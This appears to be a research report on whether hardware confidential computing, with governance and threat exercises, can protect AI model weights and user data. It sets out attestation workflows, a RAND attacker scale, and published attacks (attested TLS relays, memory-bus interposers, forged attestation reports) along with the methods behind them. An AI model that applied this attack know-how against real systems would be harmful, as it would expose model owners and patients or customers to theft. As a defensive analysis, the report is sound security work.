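# Can hardware confidentiality, backed by governance and threat exercises, stop a determined adversary?

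## What hardware confidentiality protects, and what stopping an adversary means

Hardware confidentiality is a group of processor features that keep a program and its data secret from whoever owns or operates the computer. The processor encrypts the program's memory, isolates the program from everything else on the machine, and can prove to a remote party which software it has loaded. The industry sells the combination as confidential computing.

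In artificial intelligence, hardware confidentiality serves two kinds of owner. A company that rents out a model wants to stop anyone from copying the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever has them can run the model without the company. A hospital or bank that sends records to the model wants to stop anyone at the cloud provider from reading them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats a confidential model and confidential data as two aspects of one design. Both owners rely on a machine that somebody else holds. The provider's staff can log in to it, replace its software and physically reach the hardware, and a spy who recruits or impersonates one of them can do the same.

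### The gap between storage and use

Encryption is a mature way to protect stored data (data "at rest") and network traffic (data "in transit"). Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable cannot read the data without the key. Data "in use", the data a processor is currently working on, lacked this protection. It was unencrypted in memory because ordinary processors need unencrypted data to compute. Anyone who controlled the operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a server), could wait until the owner's program had decrypted the model and then copy it from memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents confidential computing as the way to protect data in use.

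Homomorphic encryption is a mathematical alternative that lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times in speed and size, so that even recognising simple images takes minutes. When the same researchers ran a language model in confidential mode on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI, throughput fell by 4 to 8%. That difference largely explains why the industry chose hardware. However, as Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge, the hardware approach lacks the formal guarantees of homomorphic encryption. The processor decrypts the data inside a boundary, so the data is only as safe as that boundary.

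The bounded area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operating system and the machine's operator are meant to be unable to read or alter. Intel's SGX encloses a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, which then goes by the name of confidential virtual machine. The processor gives each such machine its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller scrambles data on its way out to the memory chips and unscrambles it on the way back. (Two properties of this encryption matter a good deal later: whether the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and whether memory returns the latest value written or can return an older one.)

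Enclosing a whole machine is much more convenient than enclosing a single program, because ordinary Linux software runs inside without changes. But it enlarges the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. With TDX, the owner trusts a full operating system and its services, rather than the one program and thin layer beneath it that can suffice with SGX.

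### One encrypted model, from storage to use

The NIST draft, open for comment from 29 May to 13 July 2026, sets out a workflow with four stages, numbered 0 to 3. In its example, an encrypted model makes predictions from sample health data. The example uses an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and has no GPU.

At Stage 0, the owner rents a virtual machine that can run as a TEE, and encrypts the model before sending it there. The decryption key stays in a key management system outside the virtual machine.

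Stage 1 sets up attestation, a signed report that lets a remote party check which hardware and software are running. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes cryptographic hashes of its firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code. These hashes, called measurements, are short fingerprints that change if the software changes. The processor signs them with a key rooted in the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.

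Stage 2 concerns the relying party, the service that decides whether to trust the report. The service's owner writes the policy that sets which version of the code may run, how recent the firmware must be, and which certificates are no longer accepted.

Stage 3 is key release, the step in which a service hands over a decryption key after checking an attestation report. In the NIST example it goes as follows:

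1. The workload creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private one and attaches the public one to its request for attestation. The signed evidence goes to Intel Trust Authority, a checking service that Intel runs.
2. Intel Trust Authority evaluates the evidence and returns a token, which contains the workload's public key.
3. The workload sends the token to a key broker and asks for the key to the model.
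4. The broker compares the token with the reference values in its policy. If every value matches, it asks the key management system for the key, and that system applies a separate policy of its own. The broker then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the workload's private key can recover it.
5. The workload recovers the model key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The public key in the token ties the secret to one machine. An administrator who intercepts the broker's answer gets only ciphertext. An impostor who replays somebody else's token gets a model key that they can't decrypt without a private key they don't have.

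Attestation proves only which software started. If the policy's author approved a version with an exploitable flaw, that version's fingerprint will match the policy every time. The example also relies heavily on Intel, which makes the processor, runs the service that checks the processor's evidence and supplies the broker software. The key management system's independent policy is the main safeguard against this dependence. Anyone who has the broker administrator's password can presumably change what the broker accepts. In the demonstration, an unencrypted settings file holds that password, and Bartock and colleagues tell readers to delete the file in any real deployment.

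The draft states that the key does not leave the TEE in readable form "under normal operation", and several of its assurances apply to a platform that is "patched" and attested. These conditions are reasonable for a hospital choosing a cloud service, but an attacker targeting that hospital will look for an unpatched machine or a way to make a patched one operate abnormally.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

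Large models run on GPUs, and a GPU is a separate computer in most respects. It has its own firmware and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. A PCIe link connects it to the CPU, and NVIDIA's NVLink connects it to other GPUs. NVIDIA released the first commercial confidential GPU in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued with Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300.

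A GPU cannot form a TEE alone, so it joins a confidential virtual machine that already exists on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how. The GPU starts, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then establish session keys. Next, the virtual machine requests the GPU's own attestation report, and programs may run on the GPU only after that report has passed. The report depends on a secret that NVIDIA fuses into each chip at manufacture, and a verifier checks it against reference values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an arrangement in which one service checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence together before anyone sends the model key. The NIST workflow therefore stays much the same, except that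 the service must also verify the GPU.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared area, the bounce buffer, which the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A counter that advances with every message makes identical data encrypt differently each time and causes replayed messages to fail. Newer CPUs and Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the PCIe link directly, if both chips and their software support it.

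A firewall on the GPU keeps the host away from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the register protection on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window, as a hostile host might. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of fields that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, which left 1,042 fields. Outsiders mostly cannot tell what those fields are for because NVIDIA does not publish the specifications.

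Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both encrypt traffic between CPU and GPU. For models that need several GPUs, Hopper's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine and leaves the NVLink traffic among them unencrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose that traffic and was told it could, though equipment for decoding a proprietary link may be hard to obtain. Blackwell, by contrast, encrypts NVLink traffic. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a performance study, the B300 can also split its eight GPUs among several confidential tenants, though the untrusted host still runs the control software for the switches that connect them.

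Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's own memory (HBM), and sources disagree about whether Blackwell does. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, both generations store weights unencrypted in HBM and use access rules to control who may read them, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell's B100 does encrypt HBM, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they omit that memory from their list of what the system encrypts. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not settle the question for NVIDIA.

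The weights seem more likely to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory than encrypted. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not affect the GPU's computing speed, which is consistent with unencrypted memory, although a fast enough encryption engine would not affect speed either. An owner would be wise to assume that the weights are readable inside the package and are protected there by the difficulty of getting into it.

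The performance loss from hardware confidentiality has become small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, measured a loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference on Blackwell and 10 to 13% for training across eight GPUs. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, though its table for a large model on the B300 shows throughput losses between 1.0 and 7.5%. Neither set of tests measures security, and Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works.

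### What the vendor promises and what it excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is unusually plain about the limits of its protection. It promises that a host administrator should be unable to read the virtual machine's memory, someone who steals the disk should find no unencrypted weights on it, and ordinary debugging tools should get nothing from the protected workload. NVIDIA extends these protections to cover attacks by anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or datacentre, provided they act through "normal platform control".

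The exclusions cover much of what an attacker might try. One group concerns software inside the boundary. If the inference program has an exploitable flaw, the hardware protects the flawed program and whatever an intruder makes it do. If the application writes customers' prompts to a log, encrypted memory does not protect the log. A malicious virtual machine image from the model's provider is also out of scope, which matters more to the hospital than to the model company.

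Hardware confidentiality also does not cover a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, who could approve the wrong machine without breaking any encryption. It does not cover side channels either, which are leaks through timing, memory access patterns, power use or other by-products of computing. NVIDIA closes some of them, for example by switching off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, but does not promise to close the rest.

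Denial of service is the least troubling item on the list. An operator can always cut the power, but stopping a model does not leak it.

NVIDIA's documents do not quite agree on physical attacks. The *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them entirely. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones and list protection against basic ones as a goal. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a small device fitted between a processor and its memory, or on the PCIe link, to observe or disturb the traffic. The goal is that an interposer in either place should be unable to leak data or code. NVIDIA cannot meet this goal alone for the CPU's memory, which is protected by Intel's or AMD's encryption. How much protection the goal promises also depends on where one draws the line between basic and sophisticated attacks.

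### Who the adversary is

An exclusion matters only if an attacker is able and willing to exploit it. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale that sorts attackers on AI companies by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level describes the resources that one operation can draw on.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
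| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

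Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe defences on a matching scale. Each level has the same number as the attackers it should probably stop, so an SL3 system should probably stop a criminal syndicate but might well fail against a state.

An adversary's determination matters as well as its capacity. A skilled group that scans the internet for careless companies will move on from one with good defenses. A determined adversary has chosen a target, tries repeatedly and takes the easiest route that works. Most such attackers belong at OC3 or above, and OC3 already includes the disgruntled employee, who may have little money but already has access to the building.

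Repeated attempts raise an adversary's chance of success. If each attempt has a 5% chance, and attempts are independent and free of consequences, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An adversary who can choose among routes can also take the cheapest one. If reading weights out of a protected chip costs $5 million and bribing the person who controls the key-release policy costs $200,000, then the theft costs $200,000, and doubling the strength of the chip does not raise that cost.

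This is why proposals for hardware confidentiality usually come with governance, meaning rules about people, code and buildings. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, for example, separates the platform operator, which runs the servers and never holds the model's keys, from the authority that releases the keys, which by default has no administrative access to the servers or the virtual machines. Someone who corrupts the operator still lacks the keys, and someone who corrupts the key authority still has to obtain the encrypted weights. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA also suggests source code review and outside audits, which partly address software flaws that the hardware cannot detect.

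A threat exercise is a planned test of such defences, such as an adversarial review of a design, a simulated attack by a hired "red team", or a tabletop rehearsal of the decisions people would have to make. The study by Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, is a design review. They intercepted the commands that pass between the driver and the GPU's control processor and decoded 1,588 types of them. The contents were encrypted, but most of the metadata was readable in memory that the host can access, so a hostile host could follow the sequence of commands and might reorder, repeat or drop some. Gu and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too. They did not extract any weights, and they could not reach a conclusion about the path that carries the weights because NVIDIA's software for it is closed.

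### Three meanings of "stop"

People who say that a defence stops an attacker can mean at least three things, and a lot of disagreement about confidential computing comes from switching between these meanings.

The strictest meaning of stopping an adversary is making theft impossible, whatever the attacker spends. Encryption comes close to this for a file on a disk, because an attacker without the key cannot recover a well-encrypted model even with a billion-dollar budget. Homomorphic encryption would extend this protection to data in use, but it requires too much computation to be practical. A TEE cannot make theft impossible, because readable weights exist somewhere inside the chips while the model runs. NVIDIA's exclusions imply that the company does not claim otherwise.

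Stopping an adversary can also mean making theft cost more than the attacker will pay. The case for leaving GPU memory unencrypted rests on this definition. Gu and colleagues explain that reaching the memory inside a modern package means cutting through dense layers of circuitry, with a high chance of destroying the chip. That defence may be sound, but it holds against only some attackers, so any claim for it needs to be tied to a row of RAND's table. It also needs revisiting, because once one team has paid for the research to find an attack, those who repeat it pay mostly for the parts.

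The third meaning is that someone notices the theft in time to interrupt it. The size of the weights helps, because larger files take longer to copy. The model in NVIDIA's B300 tests has 397 billion parameters, stored at about one byte each, so a copy is roughly 400 gigabytes. Transferring it takes almost an hour at one gigabit per second and a little over five minutes at ten. If an alarm brings a response within that time, the adversary doesn't get a complete copy. A later response can't undo the theft, because nobody can recall a copied file.

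Attestation can't serve as that alarm because, according to NVIDIA, it typically happens only once, at startup. It would catch altered software before the key is released but miss an intruder who arrives later. Someone has to monitor the machine while it runs, and the operator is best placed to do so, but the hardware is designed not to trust the operator. An alarm is even less useful for protecting customers' data, because a single medical record is only a few kilobytes and an intruder could copy it before anyone could respond.

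## What design analysis and proofs show

Some limits of hardware confidentiality can be found by reading the published specifications, without testing a machine. Memory encryption on today's servers protects less than it did on the small chips where Intel introduced SGX. Attestation depends on a few keys. In 2026, researchers proved that several products do not securely tie an attestation report to the connection it is supposed to protect.

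### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory encryption can provide up to three properties. Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory chips cannot learn the data. Integrity means that the processor detects whether someone has changed the data. Freshness means that the processor gets back the latest value it wrote.

Suppose a protected program keeps a customer's balance in memory. It writes $900, then writes $100 at the same address after a payment. Confidentiality hides both amounts, and integrity stops an attacker from making up a ciphertext that decrypts to $5,000. But an attacker who saved the encrypted $900 can put it back, and an integrity check will accept it because the processor did write that ciphertext at that address. Only a freshness check catches the swap. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare memory without freshness to a locked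 notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Early SGX, on Intel's laptop and desktop processors, provided all three properties. It kept a counter for each 64-byte block of protected memory. Every write raised the counter, which the processor mixed into the encryption, so writing the same value twice gave different ciphertexts. The processor also stored a short tag, computed from the ciphertext and the counter with a secret key, that exposed any tampering.

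An attacker could still restore an old block along with its old counter and tag. To prevent this, the processor arranged the counters in a hash tree. Each group of counters had its own counter and tag one level up, and so on up to a few values that never left the chip. The attacker could roll back everything in memory but not those top values, and the mismatch would reveal the attack.

The tree's counters and tags took up roughly a quarter of the protected memory, and a single read could require several more reads to check the levels above it. Both overheads grow with the size of the protected memory. At the same ratio, 1 TB would need about 256 GB of counters and tags. If each node covers eight nodes below it, the tree needs eight levels for 512 MB and twelve for 1 TB.

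When Intel brought SGX to large servers, protected memory grew from about 512 MB to 1 TB, and Intel dropped the tree. De Meulemeester and colleagues attribute the lack of freshness in Intel's server version of SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP to large cloud workloads.

Server chips rely on access rules instead. If the hypervisor tries to change a confidential virtual machine's memory, the processor refuses or detects the change. Wilke, in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, explains that these access restrictions stop hostile software, while encryption is meant to stop physical attacks. The access rules apply only to requests that go through the processor, so a device on the memory bus bypasses them and faces only the encryption. Intel states that the encryption keeps data secret only to a limited degree from someone who can physically reach the memory, and does not stop that person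 from altering data or putting old data back. Intel adds that it had already published this boundary in 2021.

Intel also offers an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that restores the tags but not the tree. It can detect some tampering, but not if someone replaces a block with an older copy and that copy's tag.

### How deterministic encryption leaks a secret

Dropping the counters also weakened confidentiality. Intel's server chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which works on 16-byte blocks and mixes in a value derived from the address, called a tweak. The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But it doesn't change between writes to the same address, so the same data there always produces the same ciphertext, which is called deterministic encryption.

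Suppose a program processes a secret 256-bit number four bits at a time. Four bits can take 16 values, so the program keeps a table of 16 entries. At each step it copies the entry it needs to a fixed working address and reads it from there. An observer on the memory bus cannot decrypt anything, but only 16 different ciphertexts ever appear at that address. If the observer has watched the program handle numbers they already knew, they can match each ciphertext to its value. They then learn four bits from each read and the whole secret after 64 reads, without ever learning the encryption key.

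The secret would be at risk even without the catalogue. An observer who can tell the 16 ciphertexts apart, but doesn't know which value each one represents, has 16! possible ways to match them to values, or about 2 × 10¹³. A computer can search that many, but no computer can search the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values of a 256-bit number. With the counters of early SGX, the observer would have seen 64 unrelated ciphertexts and learned nothing from them.

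Cryptographic programmers already try to keep their software's timing and choice of memory addresses independent of the secret, but that does not help here because the ciphertext itself changes with the value. Wilke showed that an observer can learn about the data just by watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes. Intel's customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the same kind of dictionary in a laboratory attack on current server memory.

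Chip designers can also make the weakness worse by accident. *Shadows in Cipher Spaces* analyses the memory encryption in CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. CSV repeats the tweak within each 64-byte block, so identical 16-byte pieces inside one block encrypt identically. An observer can see which pieces match from a single snapshot of the block, without waiting for a second write.

### Why one stolen key can vouch for false machines

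A remote customer never sees the machine and must rely on the signature on its attestation report. On an AMD server, a key specific to the chip signs the report. An AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. Meta, for example, builds AMD's root key into the clients of Private Processing, its service for running AI on WhatsApp messages. Intel's arrangement concentrates trust further, since the reports of both SGX and TDX depend on a single Intel-signed program, which holds the machine's certification key.

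Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign a report on any computer and put any measurements in it. This defeats the safeguard against replayed tokens in NIST's workflow for key release, because the attacker can sign a new report instead of replaying an old token. They generate their own key pair, sign a report that lists the approved software (even if it isn't running anywhere) next to their own public key, and receive the model key in a form they can decrypt.

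The stolen key need not come from the victim's building either. A verifier that accepts every genuine chip will also accept one that the attacker bought and attacked at leisure. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, uses the term "diversion attack" for redirecting a connection to a compromised machine. It states that the attestation key of any machine in the world is enough. Guards at the model owner's data centre offer no protection against this. According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail researchers used repeated ciphertexts to recover a machine's certification key, then used that key to produce valid reports with no TEE behind them.

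Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key once they know about the theft. A verifier can also accept only chips on a list, but someone trustworthy has to compile it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it holds, so that a customer can check that a chip is somewhere "physical attacks are infeasible". A chip can't measure whether that is true, because it depends on the organisation's staff and premises.

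### Is the report about the machine at the other end?

Even if every signing key is safe, the customer has to know that the machine described in the attestation report is the one receiving the data. Most products handle this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led two formal analyses of this combination, called attested TLS.

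An ordinary TLS client checks a certificate to confirm whose server it has reached. The earlier analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), found that the attested versions of TLS it studied check the server's software but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in a TEE. If a single TEE is compromised, the attacker can use it against all such connections.

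Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) began the later analysis in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* with a model in which they had already fixed the diversion problem. They looked for relay attacks, in which a client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another.

The result depends on how a TLS connection begins. In the opening handshake, the client and server each choose a secret number and send the other a value computed from it. Each combines its own number with the value it receives to get the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. They derive handshake keys from this secret, and then the application keys that encrypt the customer's data. The server also signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. Products with "intra-handshake" attestation send the attestation report during the handshake, usually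 inside the certificate. The hardware signs the whole report, including a free field where the server puts a value to bind the report to the connection.

The researchers tested seven choices for that field. In the table, a nonce is a random number that the client uses only once, so that nobody can answer with an old report.

| What the server puts in the report | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as first analysed |
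| A separate nonce for attestation | No product named |
| A value derived from the client's opening message (the "early exporter") | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft standard |

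The property they tested fits on one line:

*for all ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) → x = y*

If a client accepts the report *ev* on a connection with secret *x*, and a genuine server issued *ev* on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same. A relay attack breaks this rule because the client and the genuine server are on different connections, which have different secrets. The researchers stated three versions of the rule, in which the secret is the shared secret, the client's handshake key or the client's application key. The application key version is the strongest and implies the other two. It is also the one that matters to a customer, because the application key encrypts the medical record or the key to the model.

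None of the seven choices passed. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina replied in *TLS and TEEs* for Cocos AI, whose product was among those affected. In their summary of the finding, none of the choices reached even the weakest of the three strengths.

The attack is easiest when the report contains only a nonce. The attacker sits between the client and the genuine server, passes the client's nonce to the server, and forwards the server's report, which includes that nonce, to the client. The client accepts the report and starts encrypting its data for the attacker. The report is accurate, but it describes the genuine server rather than the machine the client is connected to.

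An attestation report that contains the server's public key is harder to abuse, because the attacker must also sign the handshake with the matching private key, which is supposed to exist only inside the TEE. A relay attack then succeeds only if the private key leaks or if someone outside the TEE supplied it.

The main dispute is over how much this condition protects customers. *TEE Anchor*, under its own assumptions, treats such a leak as requiring a physical attack. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure as long as the key never leaves the TEE, though they concede that its security depends entirely on this. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that a key can be exposed without anyone gaining access to the TEE. They point out that the hardware signs the public key without checking how the software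 made the private one. A weak random-number generator could make the private key guessable, and some AMD Zen 5 processors had a fault that returned poorly random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this fault broke any attested TLS product.

An attacker who can extract a TLS key from a TEE could probably read the customer's data there as well. For designs that include the public key, the relay therefore seems to give the attacker less than the headlines suggested. It matters more when the key is long-lived or when an operator supplies it from outside, because a single leak then exposes many connections. Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract each one during the handshake.

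Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores. Their vulnerability scored 7.5 out of 10 on the industry's scale, while one well-known physical attack scored 5.3 and TEE.fail has no score. They conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence because TEE.fail's missing score reflects Intel's view that physical attacks are out of scope, not how much damage the attack does.

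### How vendors and the standards group replied

Meta's case is the most instructive because experts had already reviewed the design. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that Meta's attestation reports originally lacked any proof of freshness, so an attacker who compromised one session could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server. Meta fixed this by adding the client's TLS nonce. The audit did not uncover the relay attack, which the formal analysis later showed works when a nonce is the only safeguard.

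The October 2026 version of Meta's white paper describes reports that cover both the nonce and the server's public key. In September, Sardar and colleagues had already classed this updated design as vulnerable if the private key leaks. Meta also publishes logs of its chips' certificates and of authorised hosts. If clients enforce these logs, they should reject a report signed with a key stolen from somebody else's chip. This protection probably matters more than the change in what the reports cover. However, Meta decides which chips to enter, and Cloudflare keeps what Meta describes as a simple log, without the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders detect changes to past entries.

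Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July 2026 for Contrast, its software for running confidential workloads. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) records that versions before 1.16.0 accepted a valid attestation report from any machine, provided it showed the expected software and patch levels. An attacker had to intercept the network traffic and either forge reports or extract secrets from any one TEE machine in their physical possession. The advisory lists only those versions as affected, but Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September.

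Cocos AI accepted the finding and gave the fullest reply. Its developers plan to adopt the researchers' proposed fix, which ties the report to the handshake key, and later to consider sending the report after the handshake. Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to sending the report after the handshake on 4 September. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, archived its vulnerable demonstration code in July.

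Sending the report after the handshake makes sense because TLS derives the application key from every handshake message up to the server's last one, including any that carries a report. To refer to that key, a report inside the handshake would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. A new report sent after the handshake can refer to the key without this problem. Sardar, in the abstract of a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, describes a proposed standard of this kind as still undergoing formal analysis, so it can't yet be treated as proved.

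The vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor draft keeps attestation inside the handshake but uses a different binding. Sardar and colleagues say this binding still permits relays because it involves no shared secret. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the responsible working group is making formal verification part of its standards work.

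Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to repair existing services without rewriting them. Their design, described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, attests that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw lies in one way of binding reports to connections and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Anjuna sells a competing design, but its argument seems right. A better protocol can fix the relay attack, but customers would still depend on the chip's manufacturer. SC Media lists that dependence as a remaining problem, along with doubts at Germany's federal cybersecurity office about whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

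### What a proof covers

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that takes a mathematical description of a protocol and of an attacker who controls the network, then searches for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule. People can then try any attack it finds on real software. Some IETF participants did so, building their own models and a working demonstration, which is good reason to believe the relay result.

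A proof of security is harder to apply to real systems, because it holds only for what the model includes. The attested TLS model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity, and leaves out handshakes that rely on a key shared in advance. In the model, a chip signs honest reports unless the researchers explicitly let a key leak.

Including more of a system in a formal model can change the result. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* added the phase in which the platform sets itself up to a model of Intel TDX, and found that integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed for the set of components that Intel says a customer must trust. Earlier work could not have found this because it modelled only the attestation protocol. The scope of the model also matters for bigger plans, such as RAND's design for a formally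 verified data centre.

Proofs about attestation also assume that nobody can forge the signatures. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement doesn't name the algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether attestation is affected.

Protocol models also usually assume that the measurements the hardware stores remain correct. Server memory without freshness protection doesn't guarantee this. In the DDRop attack, a TDX machine signs a measurement that the attacker has overwritten in memory. Analyzing only the messages would miss the attack, because the signature is valid and every message has the right form.

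## Laboratory attacks with access to the machine

An attacker who can open a server's case can attack the wiring beneath the protocols. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four such attacks: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. All four use an interposer on the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory modules. To protect more memory on server chips, chipmakers gave up freshness and ciphertexts that change with every write. The attacks exploit these omissions without recovering the memory encryption key.

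### Two attacks on older memory

WireTap and Battering RAM, both from autumn 2025, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before today's DDR5.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads traffic on the memory bus. It builds a dictionary of repeated ciphertexts and uses that dictionary to read a secret key while an SGX program is handling the key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes. With the stolen key, the researchers forged attestation reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They used a forged report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret its nodes share.

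Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs about $50 and can also interfere with memory. After the server finishes its startup checks, the device "turns malicious", as the researchers put it (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), and redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, the attack could read and write any SGX memory and falsify attestation for AMD's SEV-SNP virtual machines.

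Intel described both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers. TDX, Intel's newest product, runs on later servers with DDR5 memory, so it looked unaffected for about four weeks.

### TEE.fail: a key from a fully updated server

In their poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report building a working setup for bus attacks on DDR5 for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and very expensive equipment, which a 2020 paper had put at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues used their setup on fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and on AMD servers with Zen 5 processors. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected too.

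The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, control of the operating system's kernel. The researchers' cheap equipment could watch only a fraction of the server's memory, so they used the kernel to steer the data they wanted through that fraction. Assuming kernel control is fair because a TEE is supposed to protect data even from a hostile operating system. Accounts of the time needed vary from three minutes to about fifteen, either of which would fit within a maintenance visit.

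On Intel, the researchers reconstructed the machine's certification key after watching a single signing operation. The machine had every current patch and Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate", so a customer who refused unpatched machines would still have accepted it. As a demonstration, they signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the same rating.

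The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's protection, even though the attack used no flaw in the GPU. A confidential GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine it serves. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They did this with two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a language model service. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workloads ran with no TEE. A customer would have sent prompts, or a model key, to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

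AMD had tried to prevent ciphertext attacks in Zen 5 with ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. An interposer bypasses this protection because it reads the memory bus directly. Using one, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The library's "constant-time" code, written to resist timing attacks, did not prevent this. The AMD result is narrower, though, because the keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine and did not include the chip's own attestation key.

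TEE.fail would be a poor way to copy model weights directly, because weights take far too many values for a dictionary of ciphertexts. But an attacker who extracts a few hundred secret bits can forge an attestation report and obtain the model key. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that physical attacks in general can undermine the whole security model by exposing a small number of secret bits.

### What the attack meant for three blockchain services

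Blockchain services were the natural test cases because many of them let strangers supply the hardware. A stranger joins by presenting a valid attestation report, wherever their machine is.

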